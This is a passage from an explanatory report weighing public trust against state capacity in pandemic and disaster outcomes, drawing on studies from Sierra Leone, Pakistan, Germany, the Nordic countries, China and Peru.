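| Boyd, Baker and Wilson | Excess deaths, adjusted for age | Global Burden of Disease study | GHS score, with income and corruption | Preparation went with fewer deaths, but only off islands |
| Jang and colleagues | Excess deaths | National death records | GHS score within income groups | The link with preparation mostly disappeared |

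Some of these results are compatible. Trust could reduce infections by changing how people behave, while effective government keeps more of the sick alive. That would explain why Bollyky and colleagues found an effect of trust on infections and Ledesma and colleagues found an effect of government on deaths. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because Bollyky and colleagues also found no link between government effectiveness and the fatality ratio.

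Testing traits one at a time also makes each look more important than it is. In the invented data, the 75 high-trust countries average about 9 points lower than the 75 low-trust ones, and the gap between good and poor government is also about 9 points. A researcher who tested the traits separately might credit them with 18 points in total, but countries with both did only 10 points better than countries with neither. Testing them together avoids this double counting but makes the division of credit between them unstable, as described above.

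The choice of trust measure matters even within a single study. Casey found that trust in government on its own explained 22% of the variation in deaths early in the pandemic, while a measure of how far people's trust extends beyond those they know explained less than 1%.

Missing trust data also limit which countries a study can include. Boyd and colleagues obtained the trust scores that Bollyky and colleagues had used, but could not include them in their regressions because most islands had no score. Studies of trust therefore tend to leave out many of the countries where geography helped most. Their predictions for the islands they do include can be poor. Casey's model, based mainly on trust, predicted far too many deaths in Australia, Iceland, Japan and New Zealand. It also predicted far too many in South Korea, which is an island in practice because its land border is closed.

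### How much it matters that most variation is unexplained

Bollyky and colleagues could not explain 60.6% of the variation in infections between countries, even after including background conditions and both kinds of trust. Sceptics can reasonably expect a theory of national success to explain more. Some of the unexplained variation is probably luck, such as whether an infected traveller went to a crowded wedding or straight home, and some is error in the infection estimates. If errors made up 30% of the variation, even a perfect theory could explain only 70%.

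However, a factor can matter a great deal and still explain little of the variation. For a single trait in a simple regression,

share explained = (b × sₓ ÷ sᵧ)²

Here b is the change in the outcome for each unit of the trait, sₓ is how widely the trait varies between countries, and sᵧ is how widely the outcome varies. The share is small if countries hardly differ in the trait, or if many other things also affect the outcome. If every country had equally clean water, water would explain none of the differences in their death rates, even though people would die without it.

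In the study of 193 countries by Boyd and colleagues, islands had two-thirds fewer excess deaths per head than other countries. Yet their figures imply that being an island accounts for only about 13% of the variation, because the other countries differed so much from each other. Western Europe averaged 27 excess deaths per 100,000 and southern Africa 601. A small share of the variation is therefore not enough reason to dismiss interpersonal trust, which explained only 16.5% of the variation in infections.

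The formula also holds when a link is not causal, however, so the 16.5% does not show that trust reduces infections at all.

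## Does trust cause better responses, or follow from them?

A link between trust and infections could arise in at least three ways. People who trust each other and the authorities may behave more carefully, as the case for trust assumes. Honest and competent governments may earn their citizens' trust and also keep infections down by other means, in which case trust itself has no effect on infections. Or a government may win trust by handling a crisis well, which economists call reverse causation.

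Suppose that in January, half the people in each of two countries trust their government. An epidemic then misses one country by luck and kills thousands in the other. By December, trust has risen to 60% in the country that was spared and fallen to 40% in the other. A researcher who surveys both countries then will find that the more trusting one had fewer deaths, even though trust did not cause the difference.

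These explanations lead to different predictions. If trust changes behaviour, an event that damages trust should change what people do even where clinics and officials work as before. If good government produces both trust and good outcomes, the same event should make little difference. If trust mostly follows success, surveys taken before a crisis should predict its outcome much less well than surveys taken during it. More than one explanation may be correct. *Trust in Government and COVID-19 Preventive Behaviors* (Guzman-Ruiz, Choe and colleagues, 2024) describes a feedback cycle in which trust, compliance and success in controlling a pandemic affect one another.

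### Why surveys cannot settle the direction

Events change how much people trust institutions. During the West African Ebola epidemic that began in 2013, many people in Guinea and Sierra Leone believed that going to a treatment centre meant certain death, and some thought the chlorine sprayed by health workers was harming the sick. *Responding to fluctuations in public and community trust and health seeking behaviour* attributes people's resistance partly to misconceptions and partly to failures in the emergency response, which undermined public confidence. A bad response can therefore create distrust, which keeps patients away and makes the response worse.

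Surveys during Ebola epidemics in Liberia (by Blair, Morse and Tsai, among others) and the Democratic Republic of the Congo found that people who trusted the government were more likely to seek care. This fits the theory that trust changes behaviour, but the surveys measured trust without changing it, so the link may have other explanations. Someone whose brother died after a clinic turned him away may distrust the government and avoid clinics for that same reason. People who live far from a clinic may also have less contact with the state and less trust in it. Respondents who say they trust the government may also be more willing to tell an interviewer that they followed its advice.

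Questioning the same people several times removes some of these problems. Guzman-Ruiz and colleagues surveyed 760 Americans in up to three rounds between June 2020 and January 2021. They asked how far people trusted their state and local leaders to handle COVID-19, and how likely they were to wear a mask, keep their distance, wash their hands and stay in lockdown over the next week. Comparing each person's answers over time controls for traits that do not change, such as upbringing. People with more trust in local leaders reported more preventive behaviour, a difference similar to that associated with an income above $100,000.

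The method still doesn't show whether trust causes better responses or follows from them. The study measured trust by having respondents judge how leaders were handling the pandemic, so the answers partly measured performance. If people in a town stopped wearing masks and cases rose, residents might well have lost trust in the mayor. The study also recorded intentions instead of actions, and 64% of its participants had a graduate degree, compared with 14% of Americans.

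Movement data avoid the problem of people exaggerating their own good behaviour. Bargain and Aminjonov (2020) compared mobility in European regions with high and low trust. Guzman-Ruiz and colleagues list their paper among those that link trust in government to greater compliance. But trusting regions may have differed in other ways, such as how many residents could work from home. The Swiss and cross-country movement data described earlier do not show the same link.

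### An experiment in Sierra Leone before Ebola

Better evidence comes from a trial that began two years before Ebola reached Sierra Leone and had nothing to do with epidemics. Christensen, Dube and colleagues (2020), in *Building Resilient Health Systems*, worked with the government and three charities to find out whether more accountable clinics would provide better care. They divided 254 government clinics at random into three groups:

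- At 85 clinics, residents and staff met to discuss a scorecard of local health services, agreed on improvements and met again after one, three and nine months to check progress.
- Another 85 clinics competed for awards. The best and the most improved in each district won a letter of commendation and a plaque or wall clock.
- The remaining 84 carried on as before.

Neither programme supplied extra staff, medicine or equipment. Because the participating clinics were chosen at random, the groups should have been alike in wealth, remoteness and the quality of local government. Any later difference between them should come from the programmes or from chance.

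Before the epidemic, people living near clinics in either programme were about 7% more likely to use a government clinic when they needed care, and somewhat more satisfied with their health workers. The meetings also seem to have reduced the chance that a household lost a child under five, from 3.9% to about 2.4%.

Sierra Leone recorded its first Ebola case in May 2014, five months after the programmes ended. Christensen and colleagues counted reports of possible Ebola cases from September 2014 to April 2015 in 160 small areas that each contained one clinic from the trial. Most of the people in these reports did not have Ebola.

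| | Near comparison clinics | Near clinics in either programme |
|---|---|---|
| Areas | 54 | 106 |
| Reported cases | 515 | 1,530 |
| Reported cases per area | 9.5 | 14.4 |
| Confirmed Ebola cases | 21 | 248 |
| Share of reports confirmed | 4% | 16% |

Christensen and colleagues estimate that the programmes raised reporting by 62%, after allowing for differences between districts and weeks. Ebola patients spread the virus through bodily fluids once they have symptoms, so early reporting protects their families by getting patients isolated sooner. By a rough calculation, each patient infected 19% fewer people because of the extra reports.

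In the last row of the table, the share of reported cases confirmed as Ebola is four times as high near the programme clinics. If the programmes had simply made everyone readier to come forward, reports should have risen by a similar proportion among people with and without Ebola, leaving that share about the same. Those areas may have had more Ebola by chance, since outbreaks cluster in a few villages, but Christensen and colleagues reject this explanation because the programme areas were, if anything, slightly farther from the first cases. They also found that 92% of confirmed patients had symptoms before they reported, so few could have caught the disease at the clinic.

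They also compared the confirmed share week by week and found no meaningful difference. That test is weak, because about 80% of the weekly counts were zero and the researchers had to assume a share for each of those. A simpler check is to leave out the confirmed cases, and areas near programme clinics still had about a third more reports than the others. More Ebola nearby might have frightened some healthy people into getting tested, but the result suggests that the programmes increased reporting, perhaps by less than 62%.

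A smaller share of the people who reported near programme clinics died. There was about one death for every seven reports, compared with one for every four near comparison clinics. J-PAL's *Building Resilient Health Systems*, a summary by a research network that specialises in randomised trials, gives about one in ten for the clinics that held meetings. Most of the people counted did not have Ebola, so these figures are not fatality rates for the disease. Sierra Leone had no complete register of deaths, so nobody knows whether fewer people died overall.

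### Trust or better care?

Christensen and colleagues think reporting rose because people had more confidence in the clinics. They combined clinic use, satisfaction with health workers and belief in Western medicine over traditional healers into an index of perceived quality. A rise of one standard deviation in the index corresponded to 0.43 more reports per area each week. This estimate assumes that the programmes affected reporting only through people's opinion of the care, an assumption the trial could not test.

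Residents' higher opinion of their clinic may also have been correct, since fewer children died where the meetings took place. The trial raised trust by improving a service, so its results support administrative capacity as well as trust. A supporter of capacity could argue that patients trusted the clinic more because the state looked after them better.

The awards come closer to separating the effect of confidence from that of better care. They raised satisfaction by about as much as the meetings did, but did not detectably improve health. J-PAL reports 0.43 possible cases per area each week near clinics with awards, compared with 0.28 near comparison clinics and 0.49 near those that held meetings. The difference between the award and comparison clinics suggests that confidence matters even without much better care, but one that large would arise by chance about 13% of the time if the awards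 had no effect. Staff may also have become kinder or more attentive in ways the survey did not record.

Another measure from the same epidemic combined trust and capacity even more closely. Sierra Leone opened Community Care Centres, small facilities designed to calm fears about Western medicine and encourage early reporting. *Community-Based Crisis Response* (Christensen, Dube and colleagues, 2020) found that reporting rose sharply where these centres opened. The centres gave families nearby beds and nurses as well as reassurance, so the figures cannot separate the effect of capacity from that of trust.

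The centres increased testing about three times as much as the earlier programmes, but each centre cost $707,274, while the programmes cost $6,375 per clinic. Each extra report therefore cost about $38,200 through the centres and $1,100 through the programmes. However, a government has to pay for preventive programmes whether or not an epidemic comes. Christensen and colleagues calculate that the programmes are the cheaper way to contain an epidemic if its probability is above 2% or 3%, not counting their benefits in normal times.

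The researchers know of no comparable experiment that happened to precede an epidemic, so it is hard to tell how far the result applies elsewhere. Similar meetings greatly reduced child deaths in an earlier Ugandan trial but had weak effects in a later one, when far fewer Ugandan children were dying. Confidence may be easiest to raise where care is very poor to begin with.

### The CIA's vaccination campaign in Pakistan

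A case from Pakistan separates the effect of trust from that of service quality more cleanly. In early 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad. It recruited a Pakistani doctor to run a hepatitis B vaccination campaign there, hoping to obtain DNA from children in the compound. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and *The Guardian* exposed the campaign on 11 July. The Pakistani Taliban had long claimed that polio vaccination was a plot to sterilise Muslims. They could now point to a real conspiracy, and they stepped up their propaganda.

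*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2021) measured the effect on 18,795 young children born between January 2010 and July 2012. It counted a child as vaccinated only if an interviewer had seen the vaccine recorded on the child's vaccination card, because parents' memories are unreliable.

Vaccination could have changed after July 2011 for many reasons, so comparing children born before and after that date would not be enough. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann therefore compared the change in districts where Islamist parties had many voters with the change where they had few. They expected parents where the parties had many voters to hear more of the Taliban's propaganda and to find it more believable. Suppose vaccination rose from 60% to 62% in districts with little Islamist support and fell from 50% to 42% in districts with a lot. The method would attribute a fall of 10 percentage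 points to the scandal and the propaganda, because vaccination fell by 8 points where it would have been expected to rise by 2. This design, called difference-in-differences, works if vaccination would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups of districts, and trends before the scandal showed no evidence against this assumption.

Vaccination rates fell by 23% to 39% in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support, relative to districts at the 10th. Polio cases rose more in districts with more Islamist support, and parents there became less likely to take sick children to a qualified doctor. Vaccination fell more among girls than boys, which fits the rumour that the vaccine would sterilise girls in particular.

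The state's ability to deliver vaccines does not explain the fall. According to administrative records, vaccination drives after the scandal were no less frequent in districts with more Islamist support, and accounting for the drives hardly changed the result. The polio vaccine was also as safe and effective as before. This is strong evidence that losing trust can change behaviour, because the scandal should have had little effect if trust merely accompanied good government.

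Fear is another possible explanation. Seventy health workers died in a campaign of violence that began in July 2012, when the youngest children in the study were newborn, and some parents may have been afraid to open the door to vaccinators. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann offer suggestive evidence that sympathy with Islamist groups mattered more than intimidation. Because they studied the scandal and the propaganda together, they cannot say how much damage the scandal would have done alone. In an article for general readers, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021) stress that groups that want to spread mistrust can magnify such events.

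Pakistani parents had reason to be suspicious, since someone really had used vaccination as a cover for spying. Trust depended on how institutions behaved, as it did in Sierra Leone, and then affected what people did. However, a scandal may destroy trust much faster than good conduct builds it, so we cannot use the Pakistani figures to estimate how much a campaign to raise trust would increase vaccination.

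### When trust makes no difference

Many studies find no simple benefit from trust. *Political trust and health compliance during a health crisis* (2026) reviewed 151 studies of COVID-19 in 62 countries. In 63 of them (42%), the link between political trust and compliance was negative, mixed or not significant. Because the 42% combines these three results, it is not the share of studies in which trusting people complied less.

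A study with too few participants can also miss a real effect. If the true correlation is 0.11, the average that Devine and colleagues calculated for compliance, a survey needs about 320 people to have even a 50% chance of a statistically significant result. Counting how many studies found a significant result therefore makes a weak effect look less consistent than it is. The review does rule out that trust reliably produces compliance everywhere, because its results varied with whom people trusted, what they had to do, for how long and whether the law required it. For example, people may well obey a lockdown order to avoid a fine, whether or not they trust the government.

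### Sixteen German states

*Regional patterns of excess mortality in Germany during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Kuhbandner and Reitzner, 2025) seems to contradict the case for trust more directly. It compares Germany's 16 states over three years, each running from April to March. Its trust scores come from a telephone survey that asked roughly 5,000 people, shortly before the pandemic, how much they trusted governments, parliaments, parties, courts, police and public media. The states' handling of COVID-19 cannot have influenced those answers, so the study avoids the simplest form of reverse causation.

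In the first year, states with more trust had lower excess mortality (a correlation of −0.64). The correlation weakened to −0.38 in the second year and reversed to +0.59 in the third. The table shows the two states where excess mortality rose most between the second and third years and the only two where it fell.

| State | 2020–21 | 2021–22 | 2022–23 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schleswig-Holstein | −2.8% | −1.0% | 8.8% | 1.7% |
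| Lower Saxony | −1.0% | 0.6% | 9.6% | 3.1% |
| Thuringia | 5.3% | 8.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| Saxony | 14.6% | 6.3% | 6.0% | 9.0% |

Schleswig-Holstein had the largest increase and still did far better than Saxony overall. If an epidemic kills few frail people one year, more of them are left to die the next, so some catching up is likely. States with fewer excess deaths in the first two years had much larger increases in the third (a correlation of −0.86). Anything correlated with low early mortality would therefore tend to correlate with a large later increase, whether or not it caused either.

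Adjusting for excess mortality in both earlier years, using the published correlations, lowers the correlation between trust and third-year mortality from 0.59 to about 0.39. With 16 states, a correlation that strong would occur by chance about one time in six. Over all three years, more trusting states had lower excess mortality, but the correlation of about −0.48 just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The third-year reversal is therefore weak evidence that trust did harm, but the study is not strong evidence that trust helped either.

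Kuhbandner and Reitzner suggest instead that harmful effects of vaccination may explain the reversal, though they stress that a correlation cannot prove it. More trusting states vaccinated more people, and trust no longer predicted the later increase once the analysis included vaccination rates. The evidence for harm is poor because they compared whole states and could not tell whether the people who died had been vaccinated. A large meta-analysis that they cite estimated the vaccines' effectiveness against death at 91% soon after vaccination and 86% in the longer run.

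Other researchers also explain the German deaths differently. According to Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, a team that studied deaths in Frankfurt could not confirm an earlier version of the vaccine explanation and attributed the high mortality in 2022 to an intense influenza wave. Kuhbandner and Reitzner reply that states with more recorded influenza did not have more excess deaths that year. *Excess mortality in Germany during 2020–2023* found that excess deaths rose and fell with waves of reported COVID-19 deaths. According to Montag's (2025) interview with Kuhbandner, the journal asked another reviewer in December 2025 to examine Kuhbandner and Reitzner's paper after readers raised concerns.

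Kuhbandner and Reitzner make a better point about the ifo Institute's *“Excess Mortality” Well Above Average in Saxony and Thuringia* (2022), which reported that German states with higher vaccination rates had lower excess mortality in the second half of 2021. They found that the same states already had lower mortality in the pandemic's first year, when hardly anyone had been vaccinated, so something else must have protected them then. It could have been trust, but the four states with the highest excess mortality that year were all in the former East Germany, which differs from the west in many other ways.

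### Trust as a step between government and behaviour

In Sierra Leone and Pakistan, people's confidence in health services seems to have affected whether they used them, which is evidence that trust is more than a by-product of good government. The evidence also counts against treating trust as a fixed national trait, because clinic meetings raised it within about a year and one exposed deception damaged it within months.

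If competent services earn trust, and trust then leads people to use those services, trust is a step between capacity and outcomes. That complicates the regressions in earlier sections, because a researcher who adjusts for trust when estimating the effect of capacity leaves out the lives that capacity saved by making people willing to use the services.

The causal evidence is also much narrower than the claims about whole countries. It concerns confidence in health services and the decision to seek care or vaccinate a child. It includes little on distancing and nothing on interpersonal trust, so it does not support the *Lancet* study's estimate of how many infections Danish levels of trust would have prevented.

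## Can one strength make up for the lack of another?

Few governments have administrative capacity and public trust in equal measure. Some have cooperative citizens but too few nurses, while others have efficient officials whom the public distrusts. How such countries fare in a crisis depends on whether the strength they have can make up for the one they lack, or is useless without it.

### Substitutes and complements

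Economists call two things substitutes if one can do the work of the other, like gas and electric heating. They are complements if each needs the other, like a left and a right shoe. If we score trust (T) and capacity (C) from 0 to 10, the simplest formulas for the quality of a country's response (R) are:

Substitutes: R = (T + C) ÷ 2

Complements: R = the smaller of T and C

| | Trust | Capacity | R if substitutes | R if complements |
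|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 8 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Country B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Country A with 2 points more trust | 10 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Country A with 2 points more capacity | 8 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

If trust and capacity are substitutes, Country A does as well as Country B and can improve by raising either score. If they are complements, Country A's weak state limits how well it does, and spending money on a campaign to win more trust won't help.

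The right formula may depend on the task. If 80% of people want a vaccine but the state can deliver doses to only 20%, no more than 20% get vaccinated, even if officials persuade more people to want one. When the task is keeping people at home, however, enforcement can add the most where the fewest people would stay in voluntarily. If inspections keep in half of those who would otherwise go out, they raise the share at home by 10 points, to 90%, where 80% would stay in voluntarily, and by 40 points, to 60%, where only 20% would.

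Researchers test this by checking whether the effect of one factor depends on how strong the other is, which statisticians call an interaction. A larger effect where the other factor is stronger suggests that the two are complements, and a smaller effect suggests that they are substitutes. Without an interaction, the two effects add up, as in the first formula, so one strength can still make up for the lack of the other.

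### Trust and strict rules

*In trust we trust* (Zaki, Nicoli and colleagues, 2022) predicted that strict rules would save more lives where people trusted their government. It compared weekly excess deaths in 27 European countries during 2020 with the strictness of each country's rules four weeks earlier. Stricter rules and higher trust both went with fewer deaths, though the effect of trust was about half as large as that of strictness. The result for trust was much the same when trust was measured with a survey from July 2019, before the pandemic.

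The interaction was not statistically significant, and its direction was the opposite of what Zaki and colleagues had expected. Strict rules seemed to reduce deaths less in trusting countries. They suggest that people there may value personal freedom and resist compulsion. A simpler explanation, as in the inspections example, is that trusting countries have fewer people left to compel.

The result could also come from measuring the effect in percentage points. Suppose strict rules halve excess mortality everywhere, from 20% to 10% in a distrustful country and from 10% to 5% in a trusting one. The rules work equally well in both, but the regression estimate would be 10 points in the distrustful country and 5 in the trusting one.

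The estimate for strict rules may exaggerate what they achieved. The researchers used a lag of at least four weeks because that was when the correlation between strictness and deaths turned negative, but waves of infection also subside for other reasons.

Wang (2025), in *Does Government Trust Matter*, used annual data for OECD countries from 2020 to 2022 and separated mild measures (masks and public information campaigns) from strict ones (including stay-at-home orders, workplace closures and limits on travel and gatherings). The link between mild measures and deaths clearly depended on trust in government. Wang estimated that a one-step increase in the index of mild measures was associated with about 271 more reported COVID-19 deaths per million a year where 30% of people trusted the government, but about 104 fewer where 70% did.

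Masks presumably did not cause deaths in the distrustful countries. Governments required them when outbreaks were bad, and annual figures cannot show whether the requirement or the outbreak came first. Wang also left out vaccination. Trusting countries tended to vaccinate more people, so vaccines may explain some of the apparent benefit of combining trust with masks.

The evidence is weaker for strict measures. Where trust was high, they were also associated with fewer deaths in a year, but an interaction that strong would arise by chance about 6% of the time. For cumulative deaths, the interaction was in the opposite direction and not significant.

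The two studies disagree about strict rules, but both suggest that trust helps most when rules are mild. This is plausible because advice works only if people choose to follow it, while a closed restaurant keeps out trusting and distrustful customers alike. Trust may therefore make advice more effective and partly replace enforcement, but neither study is strong enough to settle this.

### Democracy and state capacity

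The best evidence that strengths complement each other concerns democracy rather than trust. Knutsen and Kolvani (2022), in *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data*, argue that a country needs both leaders who want to prevent deaths and a state able to do so. Elections and a free press give leaders a reason to act, but competent officials have to carry out the decisions.

They tested this in up to 175 countries with *The Economist*'s estimates of excess deaths up to September 2021. Their main measure of capacity was how impartially officials apply the rules, as judged by experts for V-Dem, a research project that rates political systems. On average, excess deaths did not clearly differ between democracies and autocracies. After adjusting for income, age and other conditions, they estimated that the most capable state would have about 320 fewer excess deaths per 100,000 people than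 the least capable one.

The link between democracy and deaths varied greatly with state capacity. Among the least capable states, more democratic ones had somewhat more deaths, but among states at least about as capable as Mexico or Poland, more democratic ones had fewer. Capacity had no clear link with deaths in the most autocratic countries, but the link became significant from about the level of democracy in Iraq or Pakistan upwards.

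The pattern held with a second measure of capacity, although the interaction was significant only at the 10% level in some versions of the analysis. More seriously, the 121 predictors in the model behind *The Economist*'s estimates included V-Dem's own ratings of political systems, which Knutsen and Kolvani warn could influence their results. The study also provides little direct evidence about trust, since people may distrust the leaders they elect.

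### Why trusted governments acted later

A strength can also do harm if a government relies on it too much. Toshkov, Carroll and Yesilkagit (2021), in *Government capacity, societal trust or party preferences*, examined when up to 31 European countries closed schools and imposed national lockdowns in early 2020. They measured delay by the number of confirmed cases a country had when it acted.

Countries with interpersonal trust one standard deviation higher had 240% more cases when they closed their schools. If cases double every three days, that is a delay of about five days. Adjusting for when the virus arrived and for political freedom reduces the delay to a little over three days. Countries with more trust in government and those with more effective governments also acted later.

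More testing may make capable governments look slower than they were, but the pattern was broadly similar when the researchers counted the days since the first confirmed case.

Toshkov and colleagues offer several reasons. A trusted government can try recommendations first because it expects people to follow them. Governments in free societies may hesitate to restrict movement. Those with good hospitals may believe they can deal with the consequences later, while poorer ones know they cannot. Some governments in less wealthy Eastern European countries also became overconfident after their early action in the spring succeeded, and they responded late to the second wave that autumn.

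Countries whose health minister or prime minister had a medical background tended to close schools faster. Countries that regularly consulted outside experts tended to act more slowly, perhaps because the experts wanted to keep the response proportionate. Because they had so few countries to compare, the researchers mostly tested one characteristic at a time, and they treat their results as hypotheses. Plümper and Neumayer are more sceptical, and say in *The Politics of Covid-19 Containment Policies in Europe* that political science theories have done little to explain how European democracies responded.

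A high-trust country can still act quickly. An interview published by Euradio (2022) describes Norway as a high-trust country whose policymakers knew that the health system might not cope. Its government obtained emergency powers, although it usually prefers a more inclusive style.

### Sweden, China and Peru

The table compares a country with high trust and mild early rules, one with strong enforcement, and one with strict rules but weak delivery.

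| Country and period | Excess deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|
| Sweden, 2020 | 75 |
| Sweden, 2020–2022 | 117 |
| China, 2020–2021 | About 1 |
| China, winter of 2022–23 | About 50–130 |
| Peru, to May 2021 | About 550 |

The methods differ, and only the Swedish figures are age-standardised. The figure for Peru is the government's revised count of COVID-19 deaths, which is close to estimates of excess mortality.

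Sweden relied mostly on advice in spring 2020, though it limited public gatherings, banned visits to care homes and moved teaching online for students aged 17 and over. Denmark, Finland and Norway introduced compulsory rules in March and closed schools and many workplaces. All four countries have high trust in public institutions, so comparing them shows whether trust made compulsion unnecessary. The table gives excess deaths per 100,000 from *Excess mortality in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Forthun, Madsen and colleagues, 2024).

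| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2020–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 75 | 17 | 25 | 117 |
| Denmark | 1 | 33 | 52 | 86 |
| Norway | 6 | 27 | 88 | 121 |
| Finland | 15 | 45 | 130 | 190 |

In 2020, trust was not enough to keep COVID-19 deaths low in Sweden. Research cited in *The aftermath of COVID-19* (Burström, Hemström and colleagues, 2024) found that between March and June Sweden had ten times as many deaths per head as Norway and Finland, and five times as many as Denmark. Sweden's response over those months was on average about as strict as Norway's and Finland's, but it was milder in March and April. The delay in tightening it may therefore have mattered more than Sweden's general preference for advice over rules.

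Sweden's later figures were much better. Its three-year total is close to Norway's and well below Finland's, although the margins of error are too wide to rank the countries with confidence. On a simpler measure, Burström and colleagues found that Sweden had 4.4% more deaths than its 2015–2019 average, the smallest increase of the four. Sweden, Denmark and Norway were almost equal when compared with forecasts made before the pandemic.

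Reports in March 2023 that Sweden had the lowest excess mortality in the European Union attracted international attention. Lindström (2024), in *Sweden’s excess mortality in 2020–2022 and reporting in the media*, checked the claim by comparing Sweden with Norway. He calculated 11,897 excess deaths in Sweden and 6,089 in Norway. Sweden has almost twice as many people, so the rates per person were nearly the same.

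But about 60% of Sweden's excess deaths were in 2020, before vaccines, while about 82% of Norway's were in 2022. Some of the people who died in Norway in 2022 were probably frail and had lived two years longer because of the earlier restrictions. A three-year total of excess deaths doesn't reflect those extra years of life.

Sweden's early failure was also partly due to a lack of capacity. About 90% of the people who died in the first wave were 70 or older, and half of those lived in nursing homes. Investigations blamed unprepared authorities, poor cooperation between health and social care, and too few resources in social care. Nursing-home residents can't keep away from the people who wash and feed them. Public trust in official advice could not replace the testing and medical care these homes lacked.

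China had the opposite combination of strengths. As Knutsen and Kolvani describe, it built an advanced system for reporting infectious diseases after SARS, but early in the outbreak officials detained medical staff who warned about the new virus. About five million people left Wuhan before the travel ban. From 23 January 2020 the government imposed the lockdowns, mass testing and quarantine that became known as zero-COVID. These measures worked for almost three years. *Sex- and age-specific differences in excess mortality in China* (Li, 2025) cites an estimate of only 17,900 excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, although this comes from a model because China does not publish full death records.

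China's government eased its zero-COVID rules slightly on 11 November 2022 and abandoned most of them on 7 December. About 90% of the population caught the virus within weeks. *Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID* (Fung, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviews national estimates of between 0.71 million and 1.87 million excess deaths. Officials confirmed about 81,000 deaths in hospital. *Estimate of COVID-19 Deaths, China, December 2022–February 2023* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2023) puts COVID-19 deaths at 1.41 million.

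These figures are very uncertain. Researchers had to use family surveys, university obituaries and online searches about funerals, and Fung and colleagues judged every national estimate to have a high risk of bias. Two studies used official death records, but each covers only one part of Shanghai, where deaths rose to more than two and a half times the expected number.

*Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* estimates that zero-COVID saved about 1.48 million lives before it ended, or 767,000 after subtracting the deaths that followed. By that estimate, strict enforcement was better than letting the virus spread in 2020, but the estimate doesn't show that the exit had to be so deadly. China had fully vaccinated a billion people by September 2021, but its main vaccines were less effective against Omicron, and it did not approve foreign mRNA vaccines for its own citizens.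 In May 2022, researchers published a model that projected 1.55 million deaths in its main scenario, and they recommended reopening in stages. The state could deliver vaccines and had access to expert advice, but its leaders chose a sudden exit.

Peru began a national lockdown on 16 March 2020, a week before the United Kingdom, and combined it with cash payments that were generous by Latin American standards. Strict rules and money were not enough. Many Peruvians work informally, without a contract or registered employer, and the state had trouble reaching them. Some people without bank accounts had to queue in crowds for the money meant to keep them at home.

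The Peruvian state did not know how many people were dying of Covid-19, because it at first counted only deaths with a positive test and could not test everyone who was ill. Knutsen and Kolvani report that the official toll rose from 69,342 to 180,764 when Peru widened the definition. Peru's population is much younger than Sweden's, so its result is worse than it looks from deaths per head.

Peru fits the complements model, because strict rules achieved little without effective delivery. But very few Peruvians say that most people can be trusted, so weak capacity may not be the only reason the rules achieved little. China is not a clear case of low trust either, because surveys in repressive states may be unreliable.

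### Is trust part of state capacity?

The economists Tim Besley and Christopher Dann (2023) think the dispute rests partly on too narrow an idea of the state. In *Why political trust and voluntary compliance have been key*, they describe two ways to build an effective state. A government can invest in its power to tax and enforce, or it can earn the cooperation of citizens who believe it acts in their interest. Earning cooperation is generally cheaper, because the government doesn't need inspectors for people who comply willingly.

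In an earlier article, Besley and Dann treat interpersonal trust as an aspect of state capacity. They argue that the poor results of rich, supposedly well-prepared countries don't show that capacity is irrelevant. Countries that raised more tax relative to national income tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. Excess mortality varied much more among countries with low tax revenue, and was extremely high in some of them. This suggests that capacity mainly helps countries avoid disaster, without guaranteeing success.

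The European data fit their wider account. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, people who trust state institutions more also tend to have stronger norms of compliance, such as disapproving of tax evasion. Countries with stronger norms made more of their COVID-19 policies voluntary, and Sweden ranked high on both. These are simple correlations, and none of the three survey questions used to measure these norms is about health.

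Besley and Dann also compared neighbouring regions on either side of the former Iron Curtain. People on the eastern side were 41% less likely to trust state institutions. If decades of dictatorship caused that difference, how a state behaves affects how easily later governments can act.

Under the wider definition, state capacity is the ability to carry out decisions, so a state whose citizens ignore its advice has less capacity than its budget suggests. Finding that trust matters therefore does not show that capacity is unimportant.

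But the definition cannot show whether a country lacks trust or administration. In Pakistan, vaccination fell after the CIA's deception although the state delivered vaccines as before, and in Swedish nursing homes people died despite high trust. A single capacity score that included trust would hide this difference. Researchers who averaged the two would also be assuming that one can substitute for the other. Country A, with 8 for trust and 2 for administration, would get the same score as Country B, even if Country A could vaccinate only a fifth of its people.

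## Evidence from disasters, nuclear power, food and finance

COVID-19 spread through everyday contact, so controlling it depended on what millions of people did. Many other dangers depend on what a few organisations do. A nuclear plant is safe if its operator builds and runs it properly, and its neighbours can do almost nothing to help. The same is largely true of a bank's lending or the ingredients of animal feed. In these cases, a regulator has to understand what the organisations are doing and be able to stop them.

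How far findings from the pandemic apply to another risk therefore depends on how many people must act. When millions must act, the response can work even if some of them ignore the rules. For example, if each infected person would otherwise infect 1.5 others, an epidemic shrinks once people prevent more than a third of those infections. But a single failure may be enough to cause a disaster if safety depends on only a few people or organizations. Three of Japan's 54 nuclear reactors melted down in 2011, which endangered people living nearby even though the other 51 stayed safe.

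When an industry has only a few firms, each can gain a lot from weak rules and can pay people to argue for them, while most citizens have too little at stake to follow the details. The regulator needs information from the firms, and its staff may hope to work for them later. Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control.

Natural disasters fall in between. Builders and inspectors largely determine whether houses survive an earthquake, but once a tsunami is on its way, residents' lives depend on what they and their neighbours do.

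### Institutions and death tolls

In *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (2005), the economist Matthew Kahn compared disaster deaths in 73 countries from 1980 to 2002. According to Crikey, an Australian news site, the data covered more than 4,000 disasters and 800,000 deaths. Rich countries had about as many disasters as poor ones but far fewer deaths. Kahn estimated that if income per head in a country of 100 million people rose from $2,000 to $14,000, its disaster deaths would fall from 944 a year to 180. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths.

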